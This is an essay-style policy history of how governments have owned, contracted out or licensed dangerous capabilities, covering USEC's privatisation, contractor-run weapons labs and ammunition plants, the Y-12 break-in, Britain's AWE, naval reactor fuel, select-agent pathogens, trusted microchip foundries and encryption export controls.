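The government sold USEC through a share offering in July 1998. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion and kept another $1.2 billion from the corporation's accounts. Before the sale, GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* had advised Congress to require the President's approval and to make sure the price reflected the Russian contract. The Energy Department kept title to the two plants and leased them to USEC, so the buyers got the business, the right to run the plants and a large stock of uranium. According to GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006), about a fifth of that uranium turned out to be contaminated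 with a radioactive metal, which led to years of agreements over cleaning it.

The conflict over the Russian deal surfaced within fourteen months. USEC was paying Russia about $85 for each separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, and market prices had fallen below that. In September 1999 USEC considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million. It was still making money on the Russian material because it resold most of it under older, higher-priced contracts, but less than it had expected at the time of the sale. The Energy Secretary replied that the company's real need "may be much lower, or zero". USEC got nothing, and in December it decided to stay on as agent because leaving would cost it more.

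The episode resembles a mild form of the hold-up problem that Hart and colleagues describe. USEC could resign on thirty days' notice, but it would have had to keep buying through the end of the following year. The government was partly to blame for its own weak position. A presidential order had required a committee of officials to prepare for replacing USEC, but GAO found that it had no procedure for doing so, either during the dispute or a year later.

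The government also ended up working against USEC, the company it had sold. Russia stopped deliveries several times because it could not sell the natural uranium it received in return at an acceptable price. Congress provided $325 million to buy some of it, and the Energy Department promised to keep 58 million pounds of uranium off the market for ten years to support prices. Meanwhile, USEC was selling uranium from the nearly 73 million pounds the department had given it. Its revenue from these sales rose from $25.9 million in 1997 to $101.6 million in 2000. Mining companies blamed USEC for the falling price, though one industry official told USEC there were plenty of other cheap producers.

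The promises attached to the sale proved weak. USEC had agreed with the Treasury to keep both plants open until 2005 unless certain events occurred, including a fall in its credit rating below investment grade. The rating fell below that level in February 2000, and four months later USEC announced that it would stop enrichment at Portsmouth. The Energy Department then planned to spend $630 million, partly to keep the plant ready for a restart. The law required the NRC to withhold USEC's operating certificate if granting it would endanger a reliable domestic supply. But withholding it from the only domestic supplier would also have endangered that supply, and the NRC left the certificate in place.

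A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives spent a year examining whether the Clinton administration had followed the law in selling USEC and whether the company had kept its promises. But officials from the White House, the State Department and the Energy Department told GAO that USEC was performing satisfactorily as agent. Private ownership made the deal more fragile and more expensive to manage, but the Russian programme still reached its full 500 tons in 2013.

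### Bankruptcy and public money

USEC itself did worse. Its plants used an old process that consumed enormous amounts of electricity, and it struggled to finance centrifuges to replace it. The Energy Department helped by transferring uranium that the company or its partners could turn into cash. In 2011 GAO found that the department had broken federal law by not depositing the value of earlier uranium sales in the Treasury. GAO later questioned four more transfers, made in 2012 and 2013. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the department made one of them without the required presidential finding that the uranium was not needed for national security. *US Energy Department said to have illegally transferred uranium to private firm* reports that the department responded to the objection about the largest transfer by saying the Atomic Energy Act gave it enough authority.

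USEC closed Paducah in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Senator Markey's office valued the company at about $17 million and criticized the department for continuing to subsidize it. USEC emerged from bankruptcy that September as Centrus Energy.

The government still needed the uranium enrichment that the company had been supposed to provide. The one commercial enrichment plant left in the United States, in New Mexico, belongs to Urenco, a European company in which the British and Dutch governments each own a third. International agreements allow the United States to use Urenco's technology only for peaceful purposes, so the plant's uranium cannot fuel naval reactors or help produce tritium, a gas that nuclear warheads need and that decays within years.

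So the government began to pay for enrichment again. In 2019 the Energy Department gave Centrus a contract, worth about $115 million at first, to build sixteen centrifuges on the Portsmouth site. In 2024 Congress banned Russian enriched uranium, with waivers possible until 2028, and made about $2.7 billion available for domestic production. In January 2026 the department announced the main awards, of up to $900 million each, to a Centrus subsidiary, the start-up General Matter and an American arm of Orano, which the French state controls.

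The sale was only partly to blame for all this. World prices fell, demand dropped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and a state-owned USEC would have had the same ageing plants. But a public owner would not have needed a credit rating to keep a reserve plant open. The government needed USEC's output and had no other supplier, so it kept much of the financial risk after the sale even though it had given up day-to-day control.

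### The order of release

| | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | State only | Private, under licence | Private, under licence | Private, under licence |
| Title to reactor fuel | State | State | Private, under licence | Private, under licence |
| USEC's enrichment plants | State title, contractor operation | State title, contractor operation | State title, contractor operation | State title, private tenant |
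| Permission to hold or transfer the material | State | State | State | State |
| Nuclear weapons | State | State | State | State |

The government gave up exclusive custody first, since even the 1946 Act let private researchers hold small amounts of material they could not own. It let private companies operate power reactors in 1954 and own the fuel in 1964. By then ownership was the easiest right to give up, because licences, inspections and the power to requisition gave the government most of the same control.

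The state never gave up its authority to decide who may hold or receive weapons-usable material. It also kept ownership of the weapons and of the laboratories that design them, though contractors run the laboratories. The Restricted Data rules have survived too. Officials have declassified a great deal of reactor science, but they decide item by item before anything is published, because information released by mistake, unlike a fuel rod, can't be taken back.

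## How well have state-owned plants run by contractors worked?

Companies and universities run most of the nuclear plants and laboratories that the US government owns. The Army adopted this arrangement on a large scale in 1940, when it needed ammunition quickly and had almost nowhere to make it.

### Ammunition in the Second World War

In 1940 the Army's own arsenals could supply only about 5% of the ammunition that planners expected a global war to require, and private industry could not supply the rest. After the First World War, critics had called arms makers "merchants of death", and most companies had left the business. According to Joint Munitions Command's *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010), an official Army account, only about half a dozen American companies still had staff experienced in making explosives, and the country could produce 12 tons of TNT a day. Private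 investors also had little reason to fund ammunition plants.

The US government paid for new plants and hired companies to run them. The companies could recruit workers at once, without going through civil-service procedures. The first contract went to the chemical company DuPont in July 1940, for a gunpowder works in Indiana. The Army valued experience with mass production as much as experience with explosives, and Coca-Cola and Quaker Oats were among the companies that took on munitions work.

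The Army authorised 112 plants and built 84, and at the wartime peak contractors were running 77 ammunition plants. By the time of Pearl Harbor, a new plant took nine to eleven months to go from contract to first operations. Time magazine reported during the build-up that most of the plants were ahead of schedule, though labour trouble had delayed a large one in St. Louis.

The Army's Ordnance Department owned the Lake City cartridge plant in Missouri, and the Remington Arms Company operated it, according to *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (Shaffer, Crown and Eliason, 1996). Another branch of the Army supervised construction, but Remington had to make sure the buildings were suitable for making ammunition. Excavation began on December 30, 1940, and the plant produced its first cartridges eight and a half months later.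 By the end of the war it had delivered more than 5.5 billion rounds.

Two congressional committees complained in 1941 that the Army was building needless plants when it could have made better use of existing factories. The Army replied that existing factories could not make most of what it needed, which seems right for TNT and gunpowder. But it did build more plants than it could keep in steady use. By the autumn of 1943, officials thought they had too much ammunition, and many plants had to cut production within months of starting. Then the fighting in Europe used up shells faster than expected, and the Army reopened several plants it had closed.

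Public ownership made it easier to close and reopen plants, because the Army didn't have to persuade a company to keep an idle factory. The Army put the Lake City plant into storage in December 1945 and called Remington back to run it in August 1950 for the Korean War. By June 1952 the plant had 5,621 production workers on three shifts. That number fell to 383 by 1960 and rose above 5,000 again during the Vietnam War.

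### The Manhattan Project

The wartime atomic bomb project used the same arrangement for an unproven technology. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide ran the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman ran the Y-12 enrichment plant there. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

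The companies had the engineers, and the government took on nearly all the risk. DuPont, wary after the "merchants of death" campaign against arms makers, accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and insisted that the government cover it against any damages. Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944, less than two years after the Army chose the site.

DuPont left in 1946 and General Electric took over, but the government still owned the reactors and the plutonium under that year's Atomic Energy Act.

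### Who holds what today

Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories are state-owned and run by contractors. Federal employees run the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Each of the sixteen has a management and operating (M&O) contract, under which a university, a company or a joint venture runs the whole site. A joint venture of the University of California, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle now runs Los Alamos.

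The Army still has five contractor-run ammunition plants, which GAO's *Army Ammunition* (2022) examined. They divide money and risk quite differently from the laboratories.

| | Energy Department laboratories | Army ammunition plants |
|---|---|---|
| Title to site and equipment | Energy Department | Army |
| Employer of the workforce | Contractor | Contractor |
| Who sets the work | The department, through missions and budgets | The Army, through its orders; four of the five plants also make goods for commercial sale |
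| How the contractor is paid | Costs reimbursed, plus a fee | Mostly a fixed price for ammunition, which usually has to cover upkeep of the plant |
| Who bears a cost overrun | Mostly the state | Mostly the contractor |
| Length of contract | Typically five years, with extensions | Up to 10, 15 or 25 years |

An M&O contractor can earn part of its fee, and sometimes extra years on the contract, by scoring well in the department's evaluations. It has little money to lose if a project goes badly, since the state reimburses its costs and indemnifies it against nuclear accidents. This arrangement makes sense for research, because a company can't sensibly quote a fixed price for a discovery. But the department can't rely on the contractor's fear of losses to keep costs down.

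### Upkeep and investment at the Army's plants

The ammunition contracts give companies a stronger reason to economise, but not much reason to improve the plants. Operators at four of the five plants told GAO that they couldn't earn back an investment before their contracts ended, and the state ends up paying for most modernisation. The Army had tried contracts of up to 25 years to give operators a sense of ownership, but officials admitted that this hadn't worked. Officials now think that ten years may be enough to encourage investment, while sparing the Army from running competitions more often.

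The two sides also argue about what counts as modernisation. The operator usually pays for maintenance, so it has an interest in calling a job modernisation instead. Officials gave the example of replacing a broken wooden staircase with a metal one.

Commercial sales bring in money and keep skilled workers busy between wars, but they raise the question of who should pay for the plant. At the Radford plant in Virginia, the Army spent an extra $15.7 million in 2019 because it had stopped spreading the plant's running costs across all customers. The operators complain that the Army's requirements make their products expensive. One said it employed about 70 armed guards at the state's plant, while its own similar factory had a single guard shack.

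Some of the trouble comes from the Army's internal organisation. Several Army commands share responsibility for the plants, under agreements that GAO found were up to 18 years out of date. Poor coordination between headquarters and one plant led the Army to buy a $2.8 million machine that couldn't do its job. Senator Tom Cotton was still calling for reform in 2025 (Schere, 2025, *Cotton says Army's governance model for OIB needs to change*).

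RAND's *Rethinking Governance of the Army's Arsenals and Ammunition Plants* recommended selling ten of the eleven contractor-run plants the Army then owned, citing high costs, falling workloads and a shortage of investment. The argument for keeping them is that demand for ammunition swings too much for companies to maintain spare capacity on their own. A buyer could promise to keep a plant ready, but the sale of USEC's enrichment business showed that such promises can be weak. The case for Army ownership is therefore strongest for plants that the Army would need in a war and that have few peacetime customers.

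### What the laboratories achieved

The laboratories have produced some of the largest technical achievements of the past century. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs in little more than two years. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have maintained the country's warheads using computer models and smaller experiments. In December 2022 a fusion experiment at Livermore released more energy than its lasers delivered to the target, which no laboratory had done before. The same year, Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first officially ranked supercomputer to pass a billion billion calculations a second.

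It's harder to know how much credit the contracts deserve. They let the laboratories pay scientists outside the civil-service scale, and the universities' prestige and academic habits helped with recruitment. But the state also spent enormous sums on the laboratories for decades, and laboratories staffed by federal employees have done important work too. The Naval Research Laboratory, for example, developed some of the technology behind GPS. It's safer to conclude that contractors can run laboratories that do secret and highly inventive work for decades.

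### GAO's warnings since 1990

In 1990 GAO put the Energy Department's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities, saying that poor oversight of contractors had left the department open to fraud, waste and mismanagement. Parts of the department's contract management have been on the list ever since. In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, because management there had improved. It kept on the list the office that cleans up old nuclear sites and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department responsible for the weapons complex.

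The removal suggests that M&O contracts don't inherently cause the problem, because the Office of Science uses them too. But the office also has easier work. Much of its research is open to outside scientists, who can judge its quality, and the office has fewer old buildings that contain plutonium.

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) examines the Department of Energy's clean-up office, which spends about 95% of its $8 billion annual budget on contractors. Clean-up contracts differ from those for running laboratories, but the department supervises both in the same way. It expects contractors to find, report and correct their own problems through a "contractor assurance system", and uses the results to decide where to send its own inspectors.

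GAO examined three sites. Officials at two of them, Hanford and Idaho, had declared the contractor's system effective without defining "effective" or setting any criteria for it. The Hanford contractor reviewed a sample of its most serious problems and found that it had improperly closed or poorly documented nearly 40% of them. The Idaho contractor had reported 15 incidents in eight months that put workers at risk of too much radiation. At the third site, Los Alamos, a breakdown in training led to a stop-work order in 2023 and delayed clean-up work by 90 days.

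Self-reporting can work if the owner gets good data and checks it. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) reviewed five projects. The only one ahead of schedule and under budget was also the only one whose contractors kept reliable data that federal officials could use to spot trouble early. Five projects are too few to prove much, and good management may explain both the data and the results.

### The break-in at Y-12

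The worst known failure of this kind of supervision happened at Y-12, the former enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which now stores and processes the country's weapons-grade uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the uranium storehouse. They painted on its walls and hit it with a hammer, but didn't get inside. Y-12 was spending about $150 million on security that year.

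The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures by almost everyone involved. A camera covering the spot where the activists came in had been out of service for about six months. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive stayed in his car for a time to answer a phone call, then let the activists take things out of their backpacks.

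The contractor dismissed this officer. POGO, a campaign group that investigates government misconduct, called him the one guard who had done his job in *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*, since he had apprehended the activists. The Inspector General described his conduct much less favourably, but POGO had a point that the causes went far beyond one guard.

One cause of the break-in was that the NNSA had split security at Y-12 between two contractors. The company that ran the plant was responsible for cameras and alarms, while another company supplied the guards under its own contract with the government. The guard company raised many concerns about a new security system, but the project manager, who worked for the plant operator, put off dealing with many of them. After the break-in, the NNSA moved the guards under the main contractor.

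The officials responsible for supervising both companies had also reduced their oversight. They received a daily list of broken equipment, but told investigators that under the new contractor assurance system they "could no longer intervene" as long as the contractor had some substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. One said he had instructions not to evaluate how contractors did their work. The NNSA based its high ratings for security on quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Before the break-in, senior officials had considered Y-12 one of the best sites in the complex.

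Cost-cutting also contributed, though not all of it came from a company's search for profit. In December 2011 the NNSA had told its sites to plan for smaller security budgets, and the guard company responded by ending nightly patrols inside the buildings and cutting other patrols. The NNSA had also dropped an extra barrier from the storehouse's design, a decision some officials attributed to cost.

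The problems continued after the break-in. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that an inspector preparing to test the guards' knowledge found a copy of the test in a guard official's patrol car the day before the guards were due to take it. A contractor that grades its own plant's security has a clear reason to give guards the test in advance.

### The bill for Hanford

Hanford's reactors made most of the plutonium for the American arsenal and left behind the most contaminated nuclear site in the country. About 56 million gallons of radioactive waste sit in 177 underground tanks, some of which have leaked. In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that the remaining clean-up there would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. GAO reports that the department's latest estimate for all fifteen sites still awaiting clean-up is $641 billion to $840 billion, and that work could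 continue until 2100.

The government was more responsible for the contamination at Hanford than the succession of contractors that ran the site. It owned the site, and it decided how much plutonium to produce and wrote the safety rules in secret, for many years under the pressure of an arms race. No outside regulator could stop production. A contractor that wanted to store the waste more carefully would have needed the government's money and consent.

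Environmental law can hold a contractor liable as the operator of a polluted site, even when the state owns the land. But the state often agreed in its contracts to cover cleanup costs, so taxpayers bear most of them. Private ownership wouldn't necessarily have protected taxpayers. The owner of the private fuel-reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, gave it up, and the public paid most of the cleanup costs.

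The clean-up now depends on contractors too, and GAO has found that some of those involved doubt that the prices are fair, because the contractors face too little competition.

### Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain used contractors to run its nuclear warhead sites but later ended the arrangement. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence hired a private consortium, Hunting-BRAE, to run the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). In 1999 it awarded a 25-year contract to another consortium, AWE Management Ltd, in which the American defence company Lockheed Martin came to hold 51%. The ministry owned the sites throughout, while the consortium owned AWE plc, the company that employed the staff and ran the sites.

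By 2020, three large building projects at AWE were late and over budget. The largest, Mensa, a facility for assembling and taking apart warheads, was running more than six years late, and its expected cost had risen from £734 million to about £1.8 billion. AWE plc had also received a £1 million fine in 2018 for safety offences after an electrical accident. On November 2, 2020, the ministry announced that it would end the contract early.

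The Defence Secretary's statement to Parliament (Wallace, 2020) credits the old arrangement with bringing "stability" and gives almost no reasons for ending it. The government also claimed that direct ownership would help it "invest in technology" (Civil Service World, *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology*, 2020). When the Ministry of Defence took over AWE on July 1, 2021, it promised a closer relationship with AWE, better management of the warhead programme and value for money (*AWE plc transferred to the MOD*). Britain was about to design a new warhead, which made closer control more attractive.

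The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, had given clearer reasons earlier in 2020. *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, summarises them. The ministry had renegotiated the contract in 2016 to strengthen penalties and rewards, but the auditors still found the contract "not well suited" to long, complex building projects. The ministry complained that AWE had failed to supervise its subcontractors properly.

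The auditors also blamed the ministry for managing its own requirements badly and, at Mensa, for allowing building to start before the design was ready. Over the years the ministry had lost much of its nuclear expertise, so it relied on specialists lent by AWE, the organisation it was meant to supervise. RUSI warned that a change of owner would not fix these weaknesses.

The change in 2021 was narrower than "renationalisation" suggests. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses AWE's sites, says that the ministry now owns the sites and AWE runs them under a contract, employs the workers and holds the licences. This was largely true before. The main difference is that the ministry now also owns AWE plc, so it can appoint the board directly. UKGI, the government body that helps manage publicly owned companies, explains in *Atomic Weapons Establishment* that the private shareholders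 previously oversaw the company at board level under their contract. In effect, the ministry was paying the operating company's owners to supervise it.

State ownership made AWE subject to freedom of information law, which should make it easier to scrutinise. Ownership also brought risk to the ministry, which announced that it would guarantee one of AWE's pension schemes (Quin 2022, a ministerial statement).

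It's too early to call AWE's move into public hands a success. In December 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the Ministry of Defence's forecast of its nuclear spending over ten years had risen by £38.2 billion, or 62%, in a year. The increase suggests that removing private shareholders left many causes of rising costs in place. But the forecast includes submarines, which account for much of the nuclear budget, so it doesn't show that AWE has performed worse since the move.

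### Contract or oversight?

Some of these failures came from the design of the contracts. An ammunition company has little reason to install machinery that will outlast its contract, however often inspectors visit. Y-12's divided security arrangements and AWE's poor incentives for building projects were also written into contracts, although public officials had approved both.

Weak public oversight explains more of the record on safety and security than the use of contractors does. At Y-12, government officials knew that equipment was broken but believed they weren't allowed to act. At Hanford, officials approved a reporting system without deciding what it was supposed to achieve. Replacing the contractors with public employees would not have corrected either mistake, and the government also neglected safety at sites where it set the rules itself.

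Hart and colleagues assume in their model that a private owner cuts costs at the public's expense. In these cases, the public owner sometimes made the cuts. The NNSA asked for lower security spending at Y-12, and GAO found that Army headquarters had reduced the fire-service requirement at one ammunition plant to save money, despite concerns about how the plant would respond to a serious fire. Officials answer to a budget as well as to the public, and both departments and companies can easily leave rare disasters out of their accounts.

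Owning the plant gives the state the important power to replace the operator without losing the plant. Most of the workforce can stay too, as it usually does when a laboratory gets a new operator. But replacing an operator can be slow and uncertain. Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements* reports complaints from Congress and industry about long delays and the sudden cancellation of contract awards worth billions of dollars. The state also needs enough experts of its own to recognise when an operator is doing badly, and the Ministry of Defence had let too many of them go.

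## Which dangerous capabilities were left with private firms, and on what conditions?

A government that owns a plant can replace the company running it, but if the company owns the plant, the government has to rely on licences, contracts, inspections and its influence as a customer. The United States has used these tools for submarine fuel, most dangerous germs, military microchips and encryption, with very different results.

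### Clearances and foreign owners

Companies that do classified work for the US government come under the National Industrial Security Program. To get a clearance, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises most cleared companies, examines the company's ownership and record, and the senior managers need personal clearances. The company must appoint a security officer, watch for employees who might leak, inspect itself every year and report breaches. If it handles these duties badly, it can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work.

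A company must also disclose any foreign holding of 5% or more in any class of its shares, along with foreign directors, debts and income. Officials ask whether a foreigner has the power to influence the company in ways that could expose secrets or disrupt classified contracts, even if he has never used it. The restrictions grow with that power. For a small shareholder who can't appoint a director, a board resolution excluding him from classified matters may be enough. A controlling owner may have to accept cleared American outsiders on the board, and the company may still need special permission to see the most sensitive material. Under the strictest arrangements, such as a proxy agreement, the owner hands his votes to cleared, government-approved US citizens. He keeps title and the profits, but has a say in only a few major decisions, such as selling the company.

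These rules protect classified information, so a company that develops something dangerous with its own money and no government secrets may never need a clearance. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, whether or not the businesses hold clearances, and the President can block a purchase on national security grounds.

### Naval reactor fuel

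American submarines and aircraft carriers run on weapons-grade uranium. BWXT, a publicly traded company, makes their fuel at its own plants in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee. Its subsidiary Nuclear Fuel Services runs the Erwin plant. The government owns the uranium and controls the reactor designs through Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fuel Fabrication* lists the two plants as the only fuel factories with a Category I licence, which lets them hold enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. They must keep armed guards, rehearse against mock attackers and account for their uranium by weight. The licence also specifies what they may do with the uranium. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) records permission for the Erwin plant to make highly enriched fuel and to dilute surplus uranium for power reactors.

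The worst recent accident happened at Erwin on March 6, 2006. Workers drained some filters to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, and did not close the system tightly afterwards. About 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution then leaked into the glovebox and onto the floor. Workers had reported a yellowish liquid there several times before, but supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing.

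The solution could have collected in the glovebox or in a nearby elevator pit and started a chain reaction. If it had, at least one worker would probably have received enough radiation to cause acute illness or death, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007). The regulator ordered changes and carried out three reviews before letting that part of the plant restart. The company filled the pit with concrete.

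The public heard nothing about the accident for more than a year. In 2004 Naval Reactors and the NRC had agreed to mark all correspondence with Nuclear Fuel Services "official use only", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*. After the spill the NRC changed the plant's licence, and the public had a legal right to contest the change. But the Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* reports that the required notice was also kept secret until Congress found out and the NRC released the documents. The inspectors seem to have done their job, but the government's secrecy removed the outside check on them.

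Both plants still operate. WISE Uranium Project, a group that monitors the industry, lists further violations at Erwin, including some that the NRC rated at its lowest formal severity level in a December 2025 inspection report. The government also plans to rely on BWXT for enrichment. The company intends to build an enrichment plant at Erwin and expects it to be operating around 2035. The plant will first demonstrate enrichment and later produce highly enriched uranium for the Navy. It will support an Energy Department contract that Exchange Monitor's *BWXT works with NRC to license new nuclear facility* values at $1.5 billion. Until now, the United States has made highly enriched uranium only in plants the government owned.

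### Smallpox and other germs

Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Asher (2026) in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but the variola virus that causes it survived in laboratory freezers. In 1978, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England had died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. Over the next few years, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or gave them up.

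The only laboratories that may now hold the smallpox virus are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian research centre near Novosibirsk. Both belong to governments. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* describes a 2007 mandate to inspect each laboratory every two years. The latest inspections were at VECTOR in November 2025 and in Atlanta in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) reported nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction but asked for a follow-up plan. The United States had left WHO on January 22, 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), so the Atlanta inspection depended on the consent of a government that was no longer a member.

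Private laboratories may hold most other dangerous pathogens, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. The American rules for them followed two scandals. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a private non-profit supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens, but a laboratory that kept them but didn't transfer them didn't have to register.

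In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council committee said the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so the FBI's conclusion also depends on circumstantial evidence about Ivins.

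In 2002 Congress extended the rules to possession. Anyone who wants to hold a listed germ or toxin must now register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Agriculture Department run. Applicants list the germs, the rooms and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks those people, inspectors visit before the work begins, and every transfer needs approval. Of the 230 organisations registered at the end of 2024, 17% were commercial and 13% federal, and most of the rest were universities and state or local government laboratories. Eight were approved to work at the highest level of containment. Five of these were federal and none was commercial, although the rules allow commercial organisations to do this work.

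In 2024 these organisations reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, which include workers' exposures inside the laboratory. None of the releases made anyone ill. These figures are reassuring, but they depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. The programme still runs. In June 2026 the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published an analysis of how quickly it had issued inspection reports in 2025.

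Some of the most embarrassing failures since 2002 have been in government laboratories. Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn't have been* reported that in July 2014 federal employees preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory found vials labelled "variola" in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland. The six vials dated from the 1950s and had never been counted because nobody knew they were there. Two contained virus that could still grow. A year later the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for years sent out live anthrax that its staff believed was dead.

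The government has also punished its own laboratories less than other laboratories. *Select Agent Program*, an encyclopedia article, summarises testimony to Congress by Gregory Demske, a lawyer for the health department's inspector general. His office had received 68 referrals from the CDC and found violations in 30. It had sent notices of violation to five federal bodies, three universities and two other private organisations, but no federal agency had paid a fine.

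Inspectors can count vials, but counting protects germs less well than it protects uranium, because a thief can take an unnoticeable drop from a flask and grow more. Locking up the smallpox vials may also matter less than it used to, because in 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

### Microchips for the military

Weapons, satellites and encryption machines need specialised chips, and a saboteur in the factory could add a flaw that later tests would miss. In the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had its own chip plant at Fort Meade, Maryland, but the plant fell behind commercial technology.

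The Pentagon then tried buying access to private plants. After Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called for a strategy in 2003, the Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). IBM owned the plants and the manufacturing process, and made chips designed by the government and its contractors. A "trusted" supplier had to get its plant and staff cleared and let officials assess how it made and handled the chips.

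By August 2014 the Pentagon's trusted supplier programme had accredited 64 suppliers. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that only IBM could make the most advanced chips the Pentagon needed. The Pentagon's strategy dealt with sabotage and leaks but included no plan for the only supplier leaving the business.

In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, and pay the company $1.5 billion to take them. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, members complained that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had approved the sale of the Pentagon's sole American source of leading-edge chips to a foreign-owned company. The transfer went through in July 2015. The Pentagon's contract with IBM could be extended until 2023 through one-year options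 (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies), but it gave the Pentagon no way to make IBM stay in manufacturing. The President could have blocked the sale, but IBM would still have wanted to stop making chips.

Mak reported that there was no short-term alternative. A leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost billions more each year to run. The Pentagon ordered small numbers of unusual chips and wanted them for decades, while commercial customers bought huge numbers and soon moved on to newer ones. GAO found risks and limitations in all of the longer-term options, including a government-owned plant.

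The supply continued, and in 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, although the first order was for only $17.3 million. GlobalFoundries (2023) says its plants have the highest grade of accreditation, and the company's *From Fab to the Field* still lists Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont, as trusted sites. Foreign ownership therefore proved less of a problem than many in Congress had feared.

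The Pentagon lost access to the newest chip technology. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips because too few customers would pay for them. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* quotes an industry and government working group's warning that the lack of accredited plants for advanced chips could "precipitate a crisis". Since then the government has relied more on subsidies. Congress provided $39 billion for chip plants in 2022, according to GAO, and in 2025 the government converted part of Intel's share of the subsidies into a stake of about 10% in the company, without a seat on its board.

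### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so Americans needed a State Department licence to export it. They could write and use it freely at home, and private companies and academics owned most of the designs.

The export rules depended on the length of the encryption key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export some products with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made a web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days on borrowed computers. Two years later a graduate student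 in California found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise for telephones. The chip used a strong cipher designed by the NSA, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the strong cipher and shut the police out by forging the data field that identified the chip. This was possible because the field's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys were held by US agencies. The government soon gave up on the chip.

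By then strong encryption had spread. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies reached other countries almost at once. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its code in books, shipped them abroad and scanned them. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

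The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder export rules in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single review. The Commerce rules still apply, but for most products they now only require paperwork and ban sales to a few sanctioned countries.

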